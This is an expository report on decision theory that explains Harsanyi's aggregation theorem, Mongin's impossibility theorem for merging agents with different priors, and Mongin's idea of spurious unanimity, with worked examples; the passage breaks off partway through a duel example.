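# Merging agents who hold different beliefs: Mongin's impossibility theorem and spurious unanimity

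## Expected utility, the Pareto condition and Harsanyi's theorem

Bayesian aggregation is the problem, studied in economics and decision theory, of building one rational agent's preferences out of the preferences of several agents. A government faces this problem when it chooses for its citizens, as does an insurer who consults a panel of experts before deciding which policy to sell. We call the original agents the parties and the single decision-maker that replaces them the merged agent.

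The parties can differ in what they want and in what they expect to happen. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if they differ only in what they want, a rational merged agent that respects their unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this result no longer holds if they also differ in what they expect. His proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, so this section explains the theorem and its vocabulary.

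For example, two parties, A and B, have one unit of some good to divide. Each cares only about its own share and values it at its square root, so half the unit is worth about 0.71 and a quarter is worth 0.5. A gives an event E probability 0.8, and B gives it 0.2. E has no effect on how much either party enjoys its share.

### States, acts and priors

A state of the world settles everything the parties are uncertain about. The example has two states, E and not-E. An outcome is what the parties end up with, here a division of the unit. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each state. "A takes everything if E, B takes everything otherwise" is an act, and so is "half each, whatever happens". The second is a constant act because it assigns the same outcome to both states. A party's utility function assigns a number to each outcome. A party's prior is its probability distribution over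 states before it has seen the evidence in question.

An agent with prior p and utility u maximises subjective expected utility if it ranks every act f by the sum, over all states s, of probability times utility:

U(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

For A, an act that gives it the whole unit if E occurs and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Half the unit for certain has a utility of 0.71, so A takes the gamble. If A had assigned E a probability of 0.5, the gamble's expected utility would have been 0.5 and A would have declined it.

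The numbers in this formula come from choices. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish two settings in which economists derive them. In the one John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used, agents choose between lotteries with known probabilities, as on a roulette wheel, so only the utilities have to be found. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, find them by assigning 1 to a best outcome and 0 to a worst one. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that would make the agent indifferent between the lottery and that outcome. A is indifferent between a quarter of the unit and an even chance of the whole, so a quarter scores 0.5. Choosing different endpoints would only multiply every utility by the same positive constant and add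 another constant, so the scale's unit and zero point carry no information about the agent.

The statistician Leonard Savage studied the harder setting in which the probabilities are not given, which is closer to a horse race than to roulette. He started only from an agent's ranking of acts. As Mongin and Pivato state his result, if the ranking satisfies seven axioms, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility with some prior. The prior is unique, and the utility function is again unique only up to its unit and zero point.

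The prior is unique only because two of Savage's axioms make the utility of an outcome independent of the state in which it occurs. Without them, an agent who would rather win a prize if E than win the same prize if not-E may think E likelier, or may value the prize more when E happens. For example, A's choices fit a prior of 0.8 for E with square-root utility, but they fit equally well a prior of 0.5 for E with utility 1.6 times the square root if E and 0.4 times the square root if not. Choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, and these products are the same in both cases (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2).

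State independence is not always a reasonable assumption. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* recalls the standard counterexample, in which the states are "the agent lives" and "the agent dies". Even where the assumption looks harmless, it involves a choice. *State-Dependent Utilities*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, points out that the "unique" probability depends on what one counts as a constant outcome, and that there may be several candidates. Still, something has to determine the priors before anyone can claim that A and B disagree about E. In the example of A and B, state independence holds by construction.

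### The Pareto conditions

The Pareto condition, named after Vilfredo Pareto, requires the merged agent to rank two acts as the parties do when they all agree. It comes in several strengths. We write f ≻ᵢ g when party i prefers act f to act g, f ∼ᵢ g when it is indifferent between them, and f ≽ᵢ g when it likes f at least as much as g. The subscript 0 marks the merged agent.

- Pareto indifference: if f ∼ᵢ g for every party i, then f ∼₀ g.
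- Weak Pareto: if f ≻ᵢ g for every party i, then f ≻₀ g.
- Strong Pareto: Pareto indifference holds and, in addition, if f ≽ᵢ g for every party i and f ≻ⱼ g for at least one party j, then f ≻₀ g.

The weak and strong Pareto conditions differ when one agent has a strict preference and the rest are indifferent. If A prefers f to g and B is indifferent, strong Pareto requires the merged agent to prefer f, while weak Pareto allows any ranking of the two.

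These conditions are ex ante when they apply to acts, before anyone knows the true state, and ex post when they apply only to outcomes. For a merged agent that maximises subjective expected utility, the ex ante version implies the ex post one, since an outcome amounts to a constant act. The converse fails, as the example shows. Between any two divisions of the full unit, whatever A gains B loses, so they never share a preference and ex post Pareto does not constrain how the merged agent ranks those divisions. But A and B can both prefer one act to another, and the ex ante condition then requires the merged agent to respect that preference. In the rest of this report, "the Pareto condition" means the ex ante one unless stated otherwise.

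### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked in the roulette setting. Assume that every party ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the merged agent does so too, and that Pareto indifference holds. Then the merged agent's utility w is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice. For two parties with utilities u and v:

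w(x) = a · u(x) + b · v(x) + c, for every outcome x

Three outcomes are enough to see the mechanism.

| Outcome | A's utility u | B's utility v |
|---|---|---|
| x: A takes the whole unit | 1 | 0 |
| y: B takes the whole unit | 0 | 1 |
| z: each takes a quarter and half goes to waste | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a coin that both parties consider fair decides between x and y. The toss has expected utility 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as z. Both are therefore indifferent between z and the toss, and by Pareto indifference so is the merged agent. The merged agent also maximises expected utility, so it values the toss at ½w(x) + ½w(y), and therefore w(z) = ½w(x) + ½w(y). With a = w(x), b = w(y) and c = 0, the formula gives the right value in all three rows.

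Other ways of combining utilities fail this test. Suppose the merged agent scores each outcome by the product of the two utilities, or by the smaller of them, to favour balanced outcomes. Either way, x and y score zero and z scores more, so the merged agent prefers z to the toss although neither party does. If z instead gives each party 0.24 of the unit, with a utility of about 0.49, both parties strictly prefer the toss, but the merged agent still picks z. The forum post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this point to an AI that has to act for many people, which can make a choice that is bad for all of them if it follows any rule other than adding up suitably normalised utilities.

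One could average first and take the minimum afterwards. The toss then scores 0.5 while x and y score 0 each, and the merged agent never overrides a unanimous strict preference. But it no longer maximises expected utility, because an average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the merged agent is right not to maximise expected utility. With equal weights, the sum formula makes it indifferent between tossing the coin and handing everything to A, yet only the toss gives B a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that whoever chooses for society should meet ordinary standards of rationality. As Mongin and Pivato note, Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question of what those standards are. Diamond's objection is serious if fairness in the procedure matters in itself, but it applies to the premise that the merged agent maximises expected utility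 and not to the derivation.

The example with z works because the three pairs of utilities lie on a straight line. If z is replaced by an equal split of the whole unit, worth 0.71 to each party, no two distinct lotteries over the three outcomes leave both A and B indifferent, so Pareto indifference does not constrain the merged agent. A formula of the right form still exists, because three unknowns (a, b and c) can match any three numbers, but the weights may be negative. If the merged agent assigns 1 to x, 1 to y and 0 to the equal split, for example, the formula fits with weights of about −2.4 on both parties. This agent prefers the coin toss to the equal split, although A and B both prefer the split.

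Pareto indifference alone does not exclude such cases. According to Mongin, it is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of any sign, while strong Pareto is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights can all be positive. Weak Pareto guarantees non-negative weights if all parties rank some pair of acts the same way. Harsanyi used only Pareto indifference in his 1955 theorem and remarked in a note that ruling out negative weights would require one more postulate.

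Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend the coin argument to outcomes in general. Let each party's utility be 0 at its worst outcome and 1 at its best, and let the merged agent's utility be 0 when both parties get their worst and 1 when both get their best. Let a be the merged agent's utility when A gets its best outcome and B its worst, and b its utility when the positions are reversed. Suppose A receives an item it values at u and B an item it values at v, and let w be the merged agent's utility when both receive their items. Now consider two tosses of a fair coin. In the first, either both parties receive their items or both get their worst outcomes. In the second, the coin decides which party receives its item, and the other gets its worst outcome. Each party has the same even chance of receiving its item in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and so is the merged agent. The first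 toss is worth ½w to the merged agent. When B gets its worst outcome, only A's position varies, so the merged agent must follow A's ranking and value A's item at a · u. Likewise, it values B's item at b · v when A gets its worst outcome. The second toss is therefore worth ½(a · u + b · v), so w = a · u + b · v.

This argument assumes that the parties' outcomes combine freely, so that both could get their best at once. But A and B cannot both have the whole unit. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, and Coulhon and Mongin (1989) called the proof faulty and supplied another. The theorem still holds without free recombination, but the algebra is less intuitive and the weights may no longer be unique. In the table above, for example, u + v = 1 in every row, so adding the same amount to both weights and subtracting it from c leaves the total unchanged.

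### What the weights leave open

The theorem and the Pareto conditions allow any positive weights a and b for A and B, but the choice of weights determines how much each agent receives. If the merged agent must divide the unit for certain, it maximises a√s + b√(1 − s), where s is A's share, and the best share is s = a²/(a² + b²). Equal weights give each agent half. If A's weight is three times B's, A receives nine tenths.

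"Equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units of utility. Replacing B's utility function v with 10v and its weight b with b/10 would leave every decision the same. In his notes to the 1955 paper, Harsanyi observed that even people with identical preferences over uncertain prospects may have different absolute levels of utility, because such preferences don't determine the zero points or scales. At that stage he let each observer use their own weights. He later proposed choosing the utility functions so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato find nothing in the theorem's assumptions to justify this. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem in a richer framework that allows for many possible sets of utility functions. The weights in that version stay fixed as the utilities vary, but a further argument is still needed to show that they are equal. Gustafsson and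 Kowalczyk give one for the case in which well-being is comparable between people. They argue that if swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, everyone's utility must be on the same scale.

A related dispute is whether the weighted sum counts as utilitarian. Utilities derived from lotteries reflect an agent's attitude to risk, so the square root in the example may mean that A gets less satisfaction from each further increment, or only that A dislikes gambling. Sen objected, in a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) quote, that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. Fleurbaey and Mongin respond by introducing a classical utilitarian observer, who starts from an independent notion of welfare, and requiring that observer's ranking to meet Harsanyi's conditions. The dispute is secondary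 for merging agents, because a merged agent needs a rule for choosing and the weighted sum is such a rule whatever the utilities measure. It becomes relevant again when someone defends a particular set of weights as fair.

### The same lotteries for everyone

Every step of the derivation used a coin that both parties considered fair. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that Harsanyi's framework implicitly assumes this kind of agreement. People choose among lotteries whose probabilities are given, so they can differ in their tastes but not in their beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler find this restrictive because much political disagreement is about how to reach goals that nearly everyone shares.

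In the setting of acts and states, the premise amounts to a common prior. If A and B both hold prior p, the weighted sum of their expected utilities rearranges into the expected utility of a single agent:

a · Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + b · Σ p(s)v(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · [a · u(f(s)) + b · v(f(s))]

The right-hand side describes an agent with prior p and utility a · u + b · v. The rearrangement works because p(s) is a common factor in both sums. If E replaces the coin, the sums have no common factor, because A and B assign E different probabilities. An act that gives A the whole unit if E occurs, and B the whole unit otherwise, gives A a 0.8 chance of the unit under A's prior but a 0.2 chance under B's. No single lottery corresponds to that act, so Harsanyi's Pareto condition, which compares lotteries, does not yet apply to it.

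## Why a merged agent cannot respect unanimity with a single prior

### The split case

The merged agent must decide how to divide the unit between A and B before anyone knows whether E will occur. It can choose one division for both states or make the division depend on E. Suppose it gives E a probability p between 0 and 1 and maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities, with fixed weights a and b. If A's share is s when E occurs and t when it does not, the merged agent maximises

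p · [a√s + b√(1 − s)] + (1 − p) · [a√t + b√(1 − t)]

The two brackets have the same form, and each contains only one of the shares. Multiplying a bracket by p or 1 − p changes its weight but not which share maximizes it. The merged agent therefore picks the same division in both states, s = t = a²/(a² + b²), whatever its prior.

With equal weights, the merged agent splits the unit evenly, which gives each party a utility of 0.707. Both parties would prefer a bet that gives A the whole unit if E occurs and B the whole unit if it does not. Each expects a utility of 0.8 from this bet, because A gives E a probability of 0.8 and B gives not-E the same probability. The merged agent rejects the bet whatever its prior is, because the bet's total utility is 1 in either state, while the even split's is 1.414. The merged agent therefore violates weak Pareto.

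Unequal weights change who gets more, but there is still an act that both parties prefer.

| Weights (A : B) | The merged agent's choice | Utility to A and B | An act both prefer | Expected utility to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | half each | 0.71 and 0.71 | A takes all if E, B takes all if not | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| 3 : 1 | 0.9 to A, 0.1 to B | 0.95 and 0.32 | A takes all if E; 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B if not | 0.97 and 0.44 |

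Such an act exists for every division that leaves both parties with something. The act moves a small amount ε from B to A if E occurs, and the same amount from A to B if it does not. Each party thinks it will gain ε with probability 0.8 and lose ε with probability 0.2. For a small enough ε the square root is nearly a straight line, so both parties' expected utilities rise. Only weightings that give one party zero weight avoid this, because the other party then takes everything in both states and no bet can give it more.

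To respect unanimity, a merged agent that copies one party's utility must also copy that party's prior. Suppose the merged agent cares only about A's share but gives E a probability of 0.3. A and B both prefer the original bet to its reverse, in which B takes everything if E occurs and A takes everything if not, because each expects to win the original with probability 0.8 and the reverse with probability 0.2. The merged agent prefers the reverse, because it gives A a 0.7 chance of winning that bet and only a 0.3 chance of winning the original.

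### The proof

The split case assumed that the merged agent's utility is a weighted sum of A's and B's. Mongin derives this from Pareto indifference, for any number of parties and any finite number of states. He uses a framework that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act may assign to each state a lottery with agreed odds instead of a definite outcome. These lotteries allow the coin toss that Harsanyi's argument relied on. A and B disagree about E but agree about the coin, so each values a fair toss between two acts at the average of its expected utilities for them. The merged agent does the same, so Harsanyi's reasoning about outcomes also applies to acts.

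Write Uᵢ(f) for party i's expected utility from act f, calculated with its own prior, and U₀(f) for the merged agent's. Pareto indifference holds if and only if there are weights aᵢ such that, for every act f,

U₀(f) = Σ aᵢ · Uᵢ(f)

The sum runs over the parties, and at this stage the weights can have any sign. The right side generally also includes a constant, but it disappears if we set everyone's utility to 0 at one reference outcome. In the split case, this can be the outcome in which the whole unit is wasted.

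The rest of the proof applies this equation to two simple kinds of act. Take first a constant act with outcome x. Probabilities sum to one, so all the priors drop out:

u₀(x) = Σ aᵢ · uᵢ(x)

Now take an act that gives x in a single state s and the reference outcome in every other state. Only state s contributes to anyone's expected utility:

p₀(s) · u₀(x) = Σ aᵢ · pᵢ(s) · uᵢ(x)

Multiplying the constant-act equation by p₀(s) and subtracting the one-state equation gives, for every state s and outcome x,

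Σ aᵢ · [p₀(s) − pᵢ(s)] · uᵢ(x) = 0

In the split case, let s be E and let x be the outcome in which A takes the whole unit. This is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, so the equation becomes a · (p₀ − 0.8) = 0. If B takes the whole unit instead, it becomes b · (p₀ − 0.2) = 0. The merged agent's probability for E, p₀, cannot be both 0.8 and 0.2, so at least one weight is zero. They cannot both be zero, because the merged agent would then be indifferent between all acts, which the axioms exclude. So exactly one party has a nonzero weight, and the merged agent has that party's prior and utility.

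As the one-state acts show, Pareto indifference requires the merged agent to value a prize for A at A's odds and a prize for B at B's odds, but a single prior gives it only one set of odds for both.

The same argument applies to any other two parties. If neither party's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, the final equation can hold for every outcome only if both coefficients are zero in every state. Any party with a non-zero weight must therefore have the merged agent's prior, so two parties with different priors cannot both have non-zero weights.

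The problem also appears if we try to average beliefs and utilities separately. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, calls the constraint "overdetermined", because the merged utility has to be a weighted combination of the parties' utilities while the merged prior has to be a weighted combination of their priors. Suppose the merged prior is c times A's prior plus d times B's, with c + d = 1, and the merged utility is a times A's plus b times B's. Multiplying prior by utility gives four terms, including one with coefficient c · b that pairs A's probabilities with B's utilities and one with coefficient d · a that pairs B's probabilities with A's utilities. Neither pairing occurs in the weighted sum of expected utilities, where each party's probabilities multiply only its own utilities, so both coefficients must be zero. If c is nonzero, b must be zero. Then a is nonzero, so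 d must be zero, and A dictates. If c is zero, B dictates by the same reasoning.

Two parties with different priors can still merge without either dictating the prior if their utilities are related. If they have the same utility function, the one-state equation makes the merged agent's prior an average of theirs, weighted by the utility weights. They can also merge if their interests are exactly opposed, but the result is odd. Suppose A and B valued their shares linearly and nothing could go to waste, so that B's utility was 1 minus A's. With a weight of 9 on A and 1 on B, the weighted sum of expected utilities is 7 times A's share if E, plus 1 times A's share if not, plus a constant. An agent that cared only about A's share and gave E a probability of 7/8, or 0.875, would maximise the same thing. The merged agent therefore has A's tastes and is more confident of E than either party, which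 is hardly a compromise.

### What each Pareto condition leaves

Mongin states the two-party result separately for each Pareto condition. Each version assumes that the parties' priors differ and that their utilities are not related in either of these ways.

| Condition on the merged agent | Merged agents that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | those with one party's prior and either that party's utility or its negative |
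| Weak Pareto | those with one party's prior and that party's utility |
| Strong Pareto | none |

If a merged agent has A's prior and the negative of A's utility, A is an inverse dictator. The agent satisfies Pareto indifference because it is indifferent between the same acts as A, even though it always chooses what A likes least. Weak Pareto excludes this agent. For example, A and B both prefer getting a quarter each to getting nothing, while the merged agent prefers that they get nothing. Mongin proves that the parties always share some strict preference when their utilities are independent, so he does not need to assume it.

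Strong Pareto excludes even ordinary dictatorship. Suppose the merged agent copies A and must choose between an even split and an act that gives A half and wastes the rest. A is indifferent and B prefers the split, so strong Pareto requires the merged agent to prefer the split too. That requires a positive weight on B's utility, which, by the proof, is possible only if the merged agent has B's prior. But A's utility must also have a positive weight, which requires A's prior, and the two priors differ.

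The merged agent could follow A's preferences and use B's only to break A's ties. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, but it is not expected utility maximisation. No gain to B would make up for even the smallest loss to A, and no pair of finite weights produces such a ranking.

### Three or more parties

With three or more parties, Mongin's theorem requires one of two conditions, both stronger than everyone having a different prior and a different utility function. Each condition leads to a different kind of dictatorship.

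The condition on utilities is affine independence, which means that no party's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, even if weights can be negative. Mongin shows that this is equivalent to saying that, for every party, there are two lotteries between which that party has a strict preference while all the others are indifferent. Under this condition, every coefficient in the final equation of the proof must again be zero, so each party either has the merged agent's prior or has no weight. Several parties may share that prior, so the merged agent's utility need not be a copy of any one party's.

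The condition on priors is linear independence, meaning that no party's prior is a weighted combination of the others', again with weights of any sign. This requires at least as many states as parties. Here the utilities have to coincide. Take an outcome x with u₀(x) different from zero and divide the one-state equation by u₀(x). The merged prior is then a combination of the parties' priors with coefficients aᵢ · uᵢ(x)/u₀(x). Independent priors can produce a given merged prior in only one way, so these coefficients must be the same for every such x. Each party with a non-zero weight therefore has the same utility function as the merged agent, up to scale and sign. Under weak Pareto, the sign must be positive for at least one of these parties, and that party is a utility dictator.

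If the priors are independent and the utilities are independent, one party dictates both the merged agent's prior and its utility. Under Pareto indifference alone, that party may instead be an inverse dictator, whose utility the merged agent reverses. Strong Pareto also requires every party's weight to be positive. When the utilities are independent, it can therefore hold only if all the priors are the same, and when the priors are independent, only if all the utilities are the same up to scale and sign.

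Without these conditions, real compromises are possible. Suppose the split case has two more parties. C cares about A's share but gives E a probability of 0.2, as B does. D cares about B's share but gives E a probability of 0.8, as A does. Each party's expected utility has a weight of 1 in the sum. If E occurs, the coefficient on the utility of A's share is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, and the coefficient on the utility of B's share is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1. Both coefficients are also 1 if E does not occur. The sum is therefore the expected utility of an agent that weighs the two shares equally and gives E a probability of 0.5, which none of the four parties does. This agent satisfies even strong Pareto, because all the weights are positive. It still prefers the even split to the bet, but now C agrees, because C expects only 0.2 from the bet.

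Other weights work too, as long as the average probability of E among those who care about A's share equals the average among those who care about B's. In the original split case these averages are 0.8 and 0.2, because belief and interest are perfectly correlated. Mongin gave a non-trivial solution in his earlier paper, and he cites another by Goodman from 1988.

How much the theorem covers therefore depends on what the parties are deciding. When they divide private goods, affine independence is easy to satisfy. If a thousand claimants each care only about their own share, one can always vary one claimant's share without changing the others', so every claimant whose prior differs from the merged agent's has a weight of zero. The independence conditions fail when a large electorate chooses among a few public policies. With three possible outcomes, at most two utility functions can be affinely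 independent, and with ten states, at most ten priors can be linearly independent. Whether a compromise exists then depends on the voters' particular beliefs and values. Mongin describes the conditions as "more technical, less interpretable" than those for two parties.

### What the theorem rules out

A merged agent can always satisfy every Pareto condition by adding up the parties' expected utilities, each calculated with its owner's beliefs. In the split case with equal weights, it would maximise

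[0.8√s + 0.2√(1 − s)] + [0.2√t + 0.8√(1 − t)]

where s is again A's share if E occurs and t is A's share if it does not. The best choice is s = 16/17 and t = 1/17. Each party then expects about 0.825, which is more than the 0.8 it expects from the bet. No act gives one party a higher expected utility without giving the other a lower one, because any such act would raise the sum.

This agent is consistent, but it does not have a single prior and a state-independent utility function. It would rather A took everything if E occurs, and B took everything if E does not occur. For an agent the theorem covers, the state that occurs can change how much an outcome counts in the total, but not which of two outcomes is better. Mongin shows that without the requirement of state independence, weighted sums of this kind are the only rankings that satisfy the Pareto conditions. He doesn't regard this as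 a satisfactory solution, because the agent's choices no longer determine its probabilities. In his words, "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

The theorem rules out combining the Pareto condition for all acts, a single prior with a state-independent utility function, and the absence of a dictator. It does not show that respecting unanimity is impossible or makes an agent incoherent. "All acts" includes every describable bet on E. A merged agent that only chose among constant divisions of the whole unit would never face this problem, because A and B never agree on any of those choices.

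The theorem also does not measure how much the parties lose. Any difference between their priors is enough for the impossibility, but a small difference causes only a small loss. If A gives E a probability of p and B gives it 1 − p, the best act under equal weights gives each party an expected utility of √(p² + (1 − p)²). With p = 0.8 this is 0.825, against 0.707 for the even split. With p = 0.51 the gain over the even split is about 0.0001, so neither party has much reason to care that a merged agent with a single prior still violates the Pareto condition.

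The proof applies whenever the parties' probabilities differ at the time the merged agent has to choose, whatever the reason. One might object that rational parties should not have different probabilities. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, calls this the Harsanyi doctrine, according to which rational people who have the same information hold the same beliefs. If the parties could pool everything they know before merging, the argument goes, their disagreement would disappear and Harsanyi's theorem would apply. Metschl replies that a decision often cannot wait until the parties have resolved their disagreement, and that the information they would need is often unavailable. Aumann proved a related result. If two agents start from the same prior, and each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then these probabilities must be equal. The result does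 not apply to parties who started from different priors.

### From Raiffa's experts to Mongin's theorem

The problem goes back at least to Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968). Raiffa imagined a decision-maker who has no opinion of their own and consults a panel of experts about how likely various scenarios are and how desirable the outcomes would be. He noticed that all the experts may prefer one option even though the other has the higher expected utility when the decision-maker separately averages their probabilities and their utilities. Metschl gives a version with two experts, Alice and Bob, two options, x and y, and two states. Alice gives the first state a probability of 0.2, and Bob gives it 0.7.

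| | Alice | Bob | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first state | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Utility of x in each state | 10 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
| Utility of y in each state | 1 and 6 | 9 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Expected utility of x | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Expected utility of y | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

Both experts prefer y, but x has the higher average utility in both states. As in the split case, the choice of prior therefore makes no difference. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought that averaging was correct and that the decision-maker should go against the experts.

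An example like this shows only that one way of averaging fails. If Bob's probabilities and utilities count nine times as much as Alice's, the merged agent gives the first state a probability of 0.65 and values x at 4.76 and y at 6.17, so it agrees with the experts. Raiffa's example left open whether a more careful choice of weights would respect unanimity in every case. Bacharach's *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* then posed the problem abstractly, allowing people to differ over both objectives and probabilities. It still focused mainly on an executive whose honest, disinterested consultants disagree about the facts.

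In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, the economists Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) assumed that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on its members' values. They also assumed that the group adopts any belief all its members share and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. Under these assumptions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member, the dictator. The result covers every formula for combining probabilities, not just weighted averages. But separating beliefs from values is a strong assumption. It excludes, for example, procedures that give A's beliefs more weight when A has more at stake, and one might have hoped that some such procedure would succeed.

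The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish ended that hope for two agents in 1989. They asked which Bayesian agents could serve as a compromise between two agents with given preferences, without requiring the compromise to combine beliefs and values separately. If the two differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, only the two agents themselves qualify. They extended the analysis in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* and found that the conditions for a compromise remain very restrictive even if utilities can vary with the state, as long as those utilities can still be identified.

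Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the impossibility to any number of parties, identified the independence conditions it needs, and separated the effects of the different Pareto conditions. He used Savage's axioms, which provide no coin with agreed odds, but this doesn't matter because Savage's states are so finely divisible. Gilboa and colleagues, using the same setting with one further technical assumption, show that however much the parties disagree, there is always some event to which they all give a probability of exactly one half, and this event can replace the coin. The version of the proof above comes from Mongin's 1998 paper, which needs only finitely many states and uses simpler algebra. He wrote that paper mainly to find out whether state-dependent utilities would remove the difficulty.

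Mongin compares his results to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951, which also ends in dictatorship, but the causes are different. Arrow's procedure uses only each person's ranking of the options, not how strongly they prefer one option to another. It must also work for every possible combination of rankings, and its ranking of any two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Metschl explains that Harsanyi avoided Arrow's result by using utilities that measure strength of preference. This remedy does not work for parties with different beliefs, because Mongin's theorem already allows the merged agent to use the parties' full utility functions with any weights. The theorem also concerns a single set of parties with fixed preferences, so restricting the cases a procedure must handle does not help either.

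## Spurious and genuine unanimity

Mongin's theorem forces a choice between the Pareto condition for all acts and a merged agent with a single prior. Mongin thought we should give up that condition, and he had an argument for this that does not depend on the theorem. In the split case, A and B both prefer the bet on E to the even split, A because A expects E and B because B expects not-E. Mongin called this unanimity spurious because the parties share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. Unanimity is genuine if they share the reasons too.

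Mongin made the argument in a paper for a 1997 conference on utilitarianism. Economists cited it as a working paper for years before *Economics and Philosophy* published it almost unchanged, online in 2015 and in print in 2016. Fleurbaey (2020), in *Philippe Mongin 1950–2020*, credits him with coining the phrase "spurious unanimity" and gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

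### Why agreement needs reasons

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that the Pareto condition owes much of its appeal to other principles. One is democratic sovereignty, which makes whatever the citizens unanimously decide legitimate. But voters may unanimously elect a candidate for strategic reasons although many of them prefer someone else, so a unanimous decision need not reflect a unanimous preference. A second principle is that society should choose whatever makes all its members better off. Mongin takes this principle seriously, but people can prefer what is bad for them, as smokers do. The Pareto condition refers only to preferences. If those are mere tastes, he sees no reason why they should bind anyone, even when everybody shares them.

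He claims that any defensible version of the condition has to meet three requirements. "The observer" is his term for the merged agent.

- The observer must have reasons for ranking the unanimously preferred option above the other.
- The parties' preferences are not in themselves such reasons.
- The observer may draw its reasons only from the parties' preferences and from the parties' reasons for them.

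The last requirement stops the observer from introducing values of its own. Together, the three requirements imply that the observer's reasons must come from the parties' reasons. If the parties' reasons agree, the observer can adopt them. If they conflict, the observer has no permitted basis for choosing between them, so the parties' shared preference gives it no reason to prefer either option. Mongin concludes only that the observer's deliberation "has no determinate outcome", not that it should have the opposite preference. He does not assume that anyone is irrational, and each party may have perfectly good reasons for its preference.

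Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country, L, and a fast-growing neighbour, T. One group in L expects the bridge to bring in so many products, people and techniques from T that the old way of life will disappear, and it wants that to happen. Everyone else thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to add a little convenience and leave intact a way of life they love. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of L agree. They all want it, but he holds that the organisation should not use their agreement to justify funding it.

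*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which some voters want to approve an amendment and others want to reject it. Each camp believes that more than two thirds of the electorate is on its side, and both therefore support a two-thirds rule. They can't both be right, so at least one camp supports the rule because of a false belief.

### Swapping two outcomes

Mongin also gives a general recipe for such cases. Take two outcomes, c and c′, that two parties rank in opposite ways, and an event E that one party thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Let act f give c if E occurs and c′ if it does not. Let act g swap the outcomes, so that it gives c′ if E occurs and c if it does not. For any agent i that maximises subjective expected utility, the difference between the two acts is

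Uᵢ(f) − Uᵢ(g) = [2pᵢ(E) − 1] · [uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)]

The first bracket is positive if the agent thinks E more likely than not, and the second is positive if it prefers c to c′. Both brackets are positive for one party and negative for the other, so the product is positive for both parties and both prefer f. In the split case, A takes the whole unit under c, B takes it under c′, and f is the original bet. The brackets are 0.6 and 1 for A, and −0.6 and −1 for B, so both parties value f at 0.6 more than g.

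The formula also applies to a merged agent with a single prior. To prefer f, the merged agent must agree with the same party about both which event is likelier and which outcome is better. If it takes its belief from A and its ranking of outcomes from B, it prefers g. If it gives E a probability of one half, or is indifferent between c and c′, it is indifferent between the acts. As Mongin notes, an observer that shares a spuriously unanimous preference has endorsed one side's reasons, so its judgement does not rest on unanimity.

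The recipe requires the parties' probabilities for E to lie on opposite sides of one half. If A gave E a probability of 0.3 and B gave it 0.2, both would think E unlikely and they would disagree about f and g. Savage's axioms remove this obstacle because they imply that events are finely divisible. One can choose a part of not-E that both parties consider a third as likely as the whole of not-E, and add it to E. A gives the enlarged event a probability of 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, and B gives it 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47, so the recipe works. Any fraction between 2/7 and 3/8 would also work, so there are infinitely many suitable events.

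The same method works whenever the priors differ. If two parties disagree about the probability of even one event and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, then there are infinitely many pairs of acts that they rank the same way for opposite reasons. A merged agent may rarely face such a choice, though, since most of these acts are bets that nobody would offer.

### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability q, his expected utility from the duel is

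q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−5) = 6q − 5

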